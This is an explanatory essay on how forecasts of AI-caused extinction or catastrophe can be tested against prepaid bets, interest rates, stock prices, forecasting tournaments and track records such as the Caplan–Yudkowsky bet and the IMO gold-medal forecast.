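# Testing forecasts of AI catastrophe against bets, market prices, track records and policy

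## What can be tested in a forecast of AI catastrophe

Some AI researchers and forecasters think there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. A person's estimate of that probability is nicknamed their p(doom), and estimates vary enormously, even among people who have thought hard about the question. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, ran a months-long tournament on such questions. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an AI as Normal Technology essay critical of these estimates, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38%.

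*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together to understand why. The concerned side, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither side changed its estimate much after the discussions.

Economists and others have therefore tried a more indirect approach, asking what should already be visible if the forecast were right, or if the people who make it meant it. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI catastrophe to bet against the stock market, for instance in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). Others look at interest rates, insurance or government policy. How much this evidence proves depends on exactly what the forecaster predicts.

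### Extinction, survivable catastrophe and very fast growth

Extinction is the narrowest claim. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the human population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Existential risk is broader and also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects with people still alive. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 10%. Someone who answers 10% may mostly have disempowerment in mind, and a disempowered population might still hold bonds and collect on bets.

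The term "AI catastrophe" can refer to events of very different sizes, even when it excludes extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The same experts gave a 2% chance by 2100, if AI progress is slow, of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid.

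Forecasts of economic growth can also be tested. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use a threshold of 30% annual growth in world output, at which the economy doubles in under three years. Few forecasters expect growth close to that. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the median respondent expects US growth of 2.5% a year, and experts expect around 4% if AI progress is rapid. The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter infer growth of about 7% from the scale of AI investment, with large risks around that figure.

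Cowen's post quotes the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, but who also sees a non-trivial chance that it kills everyone. The usual term, transformative AI, covers both outcomes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses it for AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, whether through consumption or existential risk. Evidence that investors expect transformative AI is therefore not enough to show that they fear it.

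### Why nobody can score a probability of extinction

Forecasters usually earn trust through their record over many questions. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over hundreds of questions separates good forecasters from bad ones.

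A forecast that AI will kill everyone can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the best possible forecast was 0%, whatever the forecaster believed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have joked about betting low on extinction questions for this reason, according to a comment in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*.

Extinction also happens at most once, so there are no similar cases to average over. A good record on other questions is limited evidence, because ordinary scores barely penalize exaggerating a small risk. AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one is 95% likely to come out ahead on a logarithmic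 score, and a trillion on the Brier score. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone answers.

These forecasts also have long horizons, most of them running to 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The rest of the work on testing these forecasts is largely a search for better proxies.

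### Observable implications and the likelihood ratio

An observable implication of a forecast is an outcome that people can check now or soon, and whose probability depends on whether the forecast is right. To find some, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight forecasters how much each outcome would change their minds about extinction. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

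McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answers were expected to change minds, taking into account how probable each outcome was. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore ranks low. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths from AI and a weak response to them, reached only about 6% of the maximum possible value. That figure is rough because there were only eight raters, but it suggests that no single near-term event would settle the matter.

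The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation should move a belief. It is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds (Arbital, *Bayes' rule*).

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe, then observes something twice as probable if no catastrophe is coming. The odds of catastrophe fall from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. Of 1,000 possible futures, for example, 100 contain the catastrophe and 900 do not. If the observation turns up in 40% of the bad futures and 80% of the good ones, a person would see it in 40 bad futures and 720 good ones, and 40 out of 760 is about 5%.

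The same observation would move the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration from 20% to 11%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.06%. Bringing the experts down to the sceptics' starting point would take a likelihood ratio of about 200, or nearly eight independent observations of that strength. Independent observations are hard to find. For example, bond and stock prices come from many of the same investors, who could all be making the same mistake.

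Survival is evidence against a forecast of catastrophe, but usually weak evidence. A 10% risk spread evenly up to 2100 implies a hazard rate, the chance per year given that nothing has happened yet, of about 0.14%. Another year without catastrophe is then 99.86% probable on that forecast and 100% probable if there is no danger, so it should barely change anyone's estimate. A forecast of 50% within five years is easier to test. If the five years pass without catastrophe, its odds against the no-danger view should halve.

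An observation is evidence against a catastrophe only if it is more probable in a safe future than in one where the catastrophe is coming. People tend to overlook the second probability. If AI might kill everyone suddenly in the middle of an economic boom, then a booming stock market is about as probable with the disaster ahead as without it, and the boom is no evidence either way.

### Some financial vocabulary

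A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. If someone lends $100 for a year at 5% while prices rise 3%, the $105 repaid buys about 2% more than the $100 did. The US government sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so anyone can look up a real rate. People who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher real rates to attract their money.

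The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the interest-rate argument in January 2023, they noted that long-term real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. The hypothesis is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because traders correct wrong prices to make money, and a trader who is right about extinction makes none unless other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend it.

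A short position gains when an asset's price falls. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $100, and later buys one back to return it. If the price has dropped to $60, the investor keeps $40. If it has risen to $250, the investor loses $150, and the possible loss has no limit. A put option also gains from a fall, but the buyer can lose only the premium, which is why Cowen recommends puts to people worried about AI catastrophe. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, points out that a bet needs a defined outcome and some idea of the path towards it, since investors can lose everything while waiting for prices to move their way. He concludes, contrary to his initial view, that no bet is available to people who expect no warning at all.

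A hedge is an asset held because it pays off when the rest of a person's finances do badly. Fire insurance is an everyday example. People pay extra for hedges when they are frightened, which makes prices harder to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks in case AI destroys their earnings from work. In that model, high AI stock prices partly reflect worry.

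A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the stated belief. Quoting a p(doom) at a conference is not a costly signal, because it takes no sacrifice. AI as Normal Technology suggests that a high p(doom) may have become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. A very low one is just as easy to quote and can serve the same purpose in other groups.

### Where each claim should leave a trace

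The table shows the direction in which each belief should push, if enough people hold it and act on it.

| Place to look | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | Very fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | Only in bets that pay the pessimist in advance | Ordinary bets work | Ordinary bets work |
| Real interest rates | Up | Probably down | Up in standard models, down in some others |
| Stock prices | Down, along with everything else that pays off late | Down overall, though AI companies may rise as a hedge | Unclear |
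| Insurance | No trace, since nobody could claim | Higher premiums, or refusals to cover AI | Little direct trace |
| Personal finances | Less saving, more long-term debt | Put options, cash, safe assets | AI stocks, bets on a rising market |
| Policy | Limits on the most capable AI systems | Safety rules, liability, emergency planning | Investment in AI, help for displaced workers |

Interest rates need the most careful interpretation. Chow and colleagues find that extinction risk raises real rates in every standard model they examine. But Andrews and Farboodi note that the risk of a disaster with survivors can push rates down, because safe bonds are more valuable if they still pay out when everyone is poor and needs the money.

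Interest rates can fall even if AI speeds up growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI automates most labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls to near zero. So a low interest rate is evidence against widespread expectations of extinction or of a boom that most people share in, but not against expectations of a survivable disaster.

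Stock prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth means larger future profits, but also higher interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction lowers the value of all distant payments. Andrews and Farboodi show that this fear alone would not change the price ratio between two assets that pay on the same date, such as a bond and a share's dividend from the same year, because it would lower both prices by the same proportion.

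*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a benchmark for policy. In its model, a benevolent planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth, if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the planner accepts more risk. Real governments also worry about rivals and elections, so they are fairly likely not to act even if officials believe the danger is real.

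### Whether the forecaster is sincere, and whether the forecast is right

People often switch between these two questions in the middle of an argument. In his post, Cowen observes that few worriers buy the put options he recommends, and suggests that deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all". If he is right, he has learned something about what they believe, but their doubts don't make AI any less dangerous, just as a doctor who smokes and doubts the warnings on the packet doesn't make smoking any safer.

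Insincerity bears on accuracy in one way, because an insincere forecast is not evidence of what the expert believes. Someone who raised their estimate from 1% to 5% only because an expert said 20% should lower it towards 1% on learning that the expert didn't believe that figure, but someone persuaded by the expert's arguments has no such reason to change their estimate.

The same goes for people who dismiss the risk. An investor with a fortune in AI shares who says there is no danger has an obvious motive, but may still be right. Asking how much the investor would charge to insure someone else against an AI disaster can also test whether the investor believes the claim.

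A person's savings and debts are mainly evidence about whether they are sincere, because they show what that person believes. Past forecasts and market prices are mainly evidence about accuracy, and bond yields can't show whether a particular researcher means what he says. A bet gives some evidence about both, because the odds a person accepts show what they believe and the outcome counts for or against them, provided that someone survives to settle the bet.

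## Bets on human extinction

Suppose someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 bets $100 on it against someone who doesn't. The pessimist loses $100 if wrong and wins nothing if right, because nobody is left to pay or collect. Better odds don't help, because $100,000 due after human extinction is worth no more than $100. The optimist therefore risks nothing by offering the bet, and we can't tell how confident the pessimist is from a refusal.

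Prepayment makes a bet on extinction workable. The optimist pays at the start, the pessimist can use the money while the world lasts, and if people are still around on an agreed date, the pessimist pays back a larger sum. Econlib (2012), a US economics site, described a version of this called "uninsurance", in which people confident of disaster would sell policies that bring in money now and pay out if the disaster never comes.

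### Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn

Economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan had a long, unbroken record of winning public bets, and Yudkowsky has warned for decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky drafted. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200 plus inflation if AI outside human control has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030.

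Under the terms Yudkowsky drafted, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore lose if a disaster left a thousand survivors above ground, although McCaslin and colleagues would count that as extinction. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control, but not if someone builds an AI and turns it loose. If everybody appears to be alive, both men will treat everybody as alive, and neither can argue that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if the world ended.

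*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until April 2026, when Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, took it. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The multiple and the date are the same as in 2017, but Caplan now doubles his money in under four years instead of about thirteen, which he considers a much better deal for him. He says people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

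Colbourn had already made larger bets with other people. In 2024 a donor who put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year gave €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Another donor later gave $5,000 to PauseAI's US branch, and Colbourn promised $7,500 in two instalments, each due only if more than a billion people are alive. That bet covers more than extinction, because Colbourn would also owe nothing after a catastrophe that left several hundred million survivors.

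### The break-even belief

The terms of a prepaid bet imply a minimum probability of doom at which a pessimist should accept it. Say the pessimist receives $1 now and promises to repay k dollars, after inflation, in T years. Let p be the pessimist's probability that the world ends before then. The pessimist repays only if the world survives, so the expected repayment is (1 − p) × k. A dollar in T years is worth less than a dollar today, by a factor of (1 + r)^T, where r is the annual real interest rate. A risk-neutral pessimist, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome in money, gains if

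1 > (1 − p) × k / (1 + r)^T

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

In the 2026 bet, k is 2 and T is about 3.7 years. With r at 2%, (1.02)^3.7 is about 1.08, and half of that is 0.54. Colbourn therefore expects to gain if he thinks the world has more than a 46% chance of ending before 2030. The 2017 bet ran for 13 years, and (1.02)^13 is about 1.29, so Yudkowsky needed a probability above 35%. Spread evenly over each period, these thresholds equal hazard rates of about 15% a year for Colbourn and 3.3% a year for Yudkowsky, so Caplan's terms were much harsher in the second bet.

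Such a bet is also a loan. Doubling the money in 3.7 years is a return of about 21% a year after inflation, and doubling it in 13 years is a return of about 5.5%. Caplan described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner wondered whether it was anything more than a loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

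The interest rate in the formula is the yearly premium that the pessimist would ask for waiting if there were no danger. For someone with plenty of savings, it is roughly the return on those savings. Someone short of cash, who can borrow only at a high rate, might ask for much more, which lowers the probability needed to justify the bet.

| Real rate per year | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
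|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None needed | 29% |
| 15% | None needed | 16% |
| 20% | None needed | 2% |

At rates above 21%, even somebody who sees no danger from AI at all should take Caplan's 2026 terms.

A pessimist who can get an ordinary loan should compare the bet with that loan, because extinction cancels both debts. Colbourn has said that banks turned him down for lack of a stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year in 2024, or perhaps 7% after inflation. If he borrowed $250 on those terms until 2030, he would owe about $320 in today's money, while the bet costs him $500, so the loan is better whatever he believes about AI. Colbourn replied that the rate on such loans can jump and that he might lose the collateral. That is a fair point, but the difference in cost is large. Financially, the bet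 suits only people who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Yudkowsky had run into this problem before, when he proposed a contract between a person who expects a late apocalypse and a person who expects an early one. The first would pay the second one ounce of gold a year for a decade, then receive two ounces a year for the next decade. The economist Robin Hanson replied that such contracts would merely reproduce interest rates, which mix people's beliefs about the future with their ordinary impatience, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

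The formula also shows why most worried experts should refuse Caplan's terms. The concerned side in the adversarial collaboration gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, or 1% by 2030. With r at 2%, a borrower with that forecast should promise to repay at most about $272 in 2030 for $250 now, while a sceptic who sees practically no danger should want at least $269. The $3 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about whether the borrower will repay.

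### Whether either side gains from the bet

A pessimist who sets aside enough to repay the bet in full loses whether or not the world ends. To be sure of having $500 plus inflation in 2030, Colbourn would have to set aside about $465 now at a real return of 2%. Caplan gave him only $250, so he would have $215 less to spend in the meantime than if he had never bet. The money he set aside would go unspent if the world ended and to Caplan if it survived.

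Some critics of these challenges conclude that neither side has a coherent reason to sign. A pessimist who saves for the repayment must set aside about twice what the optimist paid, and one who doesn't save gives the optimist no reason to expect repayment.

That conclusion is too strong, because people repay debts out of things other than savings. Someone with a steady job can spend the $250 now and repay $500 from wages in early 2030. A homeowner can keep living in a house that would cover the debt if sold. Colbourn said in 2024 that he hoped to more than double his capital in futures where people survive, which would cover a doubled debt. But someone who expects such returns should use a high r in the formula, and would then find the bet attractive even with little fear of AI. Accepting the bet could therefore reflect only optimism about investments.

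One suggestion is to give the pessimist an extra year after the deadline to earn the money they owe. This lets the pessimist spend everything before the deadline, but the optimist then waits longer for payment from someone with no savings.

The optimist has to estimate the chance of repayment, which depends on the pessimist's honesty and finances as well as on whether the world survives. If Caplan could otherwise have earned a safe 2% a year, he can expect to gain on the 2026 bet as long as that chance is above 54%. If he could have earned 5% a year on shares, he needs 60%, which still leaves plenty of room for default. The 2017 bet leaves much less room, because Caplan needs a 94% chance that Yudkowsky pays to match a 5% return. One commenter thought the most relevant question was whether both men would remember and bother to settle.

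Default risk also grows with the sincerity of the belief, because a person who is sure the world will end by 2030 has no reason to keep any money for January 2030. A commenter on the 2017 bet suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his devotion to the thesis. The people whose acceptance of a bet would be the strongest evidence of their belief are therefore the worst borrowers. Econlib argued in 2012 that pessimists can't get rich from such bets unless others trust them to repay. It proposed involving lawyers and insurance companies, since the insurance market Lloyd's already covers happy events such as a hole-in-one at golf, and letting people sell uninsurance up to the value of their net worth.

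Collateral is the usual remedy for default, but it ties up money again. A house is better than cash in this respect, because its owner can keep living in it or renting it out. Colbourn looked into pledging a rental house, but heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that such a contract would probably not be enforceable. He also considered putting cryptocurrency in an automated contract, but the deposit would have had to be much larger than the debt, in case prices fell, and he couldn't have used it in the meantime.

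In the end Colbourn mostly relied on his reputation to guarantee payment, saying he valued it above the sums at stake. That is plausible for a public campaigner, because anyone who defaulted in January 2030 would be seen as both wrong about extinction and dishonest about a debt, in a community that takes bets seriously. Reputation is weaker security for a stranger, or for anyone who thinks the danger will last a few years past the deadline and has a cause that needs the money.

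### What the money is worth before the end

The formula treats a dollar spent before extinction like any other dollar. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes fun of this by noting that Yudkowsky got 13 years to have as much fun as possible with $100. Even a large sum is worth less to someone who already has enough to live on, and a person who expects to die soon may have little time to spend it. If a dollar now is worth only half as much to the pessimist as a dollar in 2030 if humanity survives, the break-even probability for the 2026 bet rises from 46% to 73% at r = 2%.

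A pessimist may also value money now more than usual. Colbourn wanted the €10,000 for PauseAI because he thought it would do much more good there in 2024 than €19,000 would at the end of 2027. If a euro spent on campaigning now is worth more than two euros later, a bet that requires repaying double is attractive at any probability of extinction, and accepting it shows that the pessimist thinks highly of PauseAI. Colbourn did put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at a little under one half. At that probability, the expected repayment is slightly above the €10,000 that PauseAI received, so in money alone the 2024 bet was roughly neutral.

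Critics replied that he could have donated his own money without promising to pay back twice as much, which is true for anyone who had €20,000 available.

A pessimist who is wrong only about the date can also lose the bet. In the LessWrong post's example, someone expects collapse between 2028 and 2030 and bets accordingly. The economy instead grows at an unprecedented rate, the pessimist loses the bet, and a rogue AI destroys civilisation in 2032. Most published forecasts run to 2100, so a bet ending in 2030 tests a belief that few worried people hold, and the bettors' heirs would have to settle a bet that ran to 2100.

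One proposed way around these problems is to bet on protective policy instead, for example that the US will impose a moratorium on new data centres before 2030. Pessimists expect to have more time to spend their money if the moratorium passes, so they should accept odds that other people would refuse. But this assumes that money is worth more to them after it passes. Pessimists who want money for campaigning may value it most while the outcome is still close, and rather little once the campaign has succeeded. Someone who simply thinks a moratorium is likely would make the same bet, so the bet does not by itself show that the bettor expects a catastrophe.

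### Small stakes and publicity

One commenter on the 2017 bet, Silas Barta, complained that the sums were trivial next to Yudkowsky's income over the period and added, "Doesn't seem like a costly bet." At a 2% real rate, the $200 that Yudkowsky may owe in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017, and he had $100 of Caplan's money, so being wrong would cost him about $55 over 13 years. That is hardly a costly signal, because plenty of insincere people would pay $55 to put their views in front of an economist's readers.

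Yudkowsky didn't present it as a strong signal either. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world, hoping to exploit Caplan's luck, and the terms required Caplan to mention this. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added that survival to 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for, so the joke reflected some real worry.

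Larger stakes would make a better signal. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), for example, records an August 2026 bet of $60,000 against $240,000 on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000 on extinction and could sell a house if he lost. In the nearly one year before the €10,000 bet, his public offer of prepaid bets had attracted one taker, for about $30.

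Sceptics should face the same test as pessimists. A sceptic who thinks extinction before 2030 is practically impossible can earn about 21% a year after inflation on terms like Caplan's, far more than shares usually return. Few have accepted such an offer. They can reasonably object that Colbourn might not pay, that the paperwork is a nuisance, or that they don't want to fund his campaign. Worried people have equally good reasons for turning Caplan down.

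Larger stakes also make default more likely. Almost anyone can find $500 in 2030, but someone who has to find $500,000 may have to sell a house, and a lender would want security for that much. Probably no stake is both large enough to be a convincing sacrifice and small enough to lend without security.

### What accepting or refusing shows

If someone accepts prepayment on Caplan's 2026 terms, an observer can infer only that some combination of fear, impatience, high expected returns, desire to campaign and desire for publicity made it worthwhile. The bet is good evidence of fear only if the other motives are weak, as when a wealthy person with cheap credit makes a large bet in private. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that some people care much more about the present than the future, or are bad at saving, so they might take the money without expecting the world to end.

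A refusal is even harder to interpret. Anyone whose probability of doom by 2030 is below 46% has reason to refuse, including many people who think AI is the greatest danger humanity faces. So do people who can get a cheaper loan and people who feel uneasy about owing money they don't expect to repay. A refusal is suspicious only from someone who says extinction before 2030 is very likely, has no better source of credit, and could use the cash.

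A bet with sharper terms would reveal more about what the bettors believe. A commenter on the 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. The repayment is a hundred times the stake, and interest at 2% a year would take over 230 years to produce that much. If the AI arrived 30 years after the bet, Yudkowsky would expect to break even only if he had put the chance of both such an AI and survival below 2%. The bet has no deadline, so a pessimist can't lose it by being wrong about the date. It would have shown Yudkowsky's belief fairly precisely if the stake had been more than $10.

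Even a sincere bet provides little evidence about whether the forecast is right. Colbourn may believe that the world has an even chance of ending by 2030, but his willingness to bet $500 on it adds no argument for that belief. If people are alive on 1 January 2030, that will count against his 50% forecast, but it should barely change the views of the experts who gave 20% by 2100, since they put the chance of surviving until 2030 at about 99%.

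Caplan's record will not resolve the question either. The optimist will win every extinction bet that is ever settled, whether the true risk was one in ten million or one in three, because if the pessimist were right, nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

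## Track records on events already decided

People who warn of AI catastrophe and people who dismiss the warnings also make predictions about exam scores, metal prices and unemployment. These predictions can usually be checked within a few years, so both sides can build up a track record. It is less clear that a good record makes someone's estimate of extinction risk more trustworthy, and the evidence so far gives little support for this.

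### Scores that reward honesty

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by saying something they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she scores 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Saying 50% also gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Competitions can weaken this incentive, because a forecaster who wants the only prize may have a better chance of winning it if she exaggerates.

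A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In a city where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

### Scoring a question nobody can settle

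Neither measure works on a question whose answer comes too late. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully therefore has an incentive to do the same research and report what it suggests.

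Forecasters rewarded for giving the same answer may agree without doing the work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if they know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others can match that answer only by doing it too.

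Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't seen scores better by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a given document, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that was not scored. This is encouraging, but the forecasters could find evidence about the answers. If everyone makes the same mistaken assumption about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it.

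### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century. Few participants changed their minds during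 four months of argument.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may not support the sceptics, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their higher score may partly reflect how well they know each other.

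In the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little risk of embarrassment. But this pattern of forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it is far more capable would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

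The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### What the tournament got right and wrong

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' forecasts on them. The largest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

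| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that assumes the questions are independent, and they clearly aren't. One surprise, how quickly language models improved, accounts for most of the result in every row. If that surprise is counted only once, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps three to one.

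The experts had no such advantage outside AI. They expected technology to move fast, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

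Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

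The most important result for AI risk is that participants' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extinction risk. Comparing forecasters' accuracy on these 38 questions therefore doesn't help in choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

Accepting the experts' view of how fast AI will advance wouldn't settle the disagreement either. After the tournament, some participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median had been 0.225% for extinction from AI, and it rose to 1% for extinction under this assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold difference remained.

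### The olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected it to be more gradual. They looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and the best they could find was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students get six hard problems over two days.

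In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on his estimate, put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Yudkowsky gets 0.71, Christiano 0.85, the tournament's experts 0.84 and its superforecasters 0.95. They all thought a gold medal was unlikely, so they did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

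Christiano had worked out beforehand that if the AI won gold, the weight given to Yudkowsky's judgment relative to his own should double, because 16% is twice 8%. If it didn't, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only 1.1, because 92% is barely more than 84%. He later added that it would be reasonable to adjust much less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question. That seems right, because a few hours' thought about school mathematics is a small sample of a person's judgment.

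More usefully, he wrote down how the result would change his own view. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters on either side make such commitments, which make it harder to explain away a surprise.

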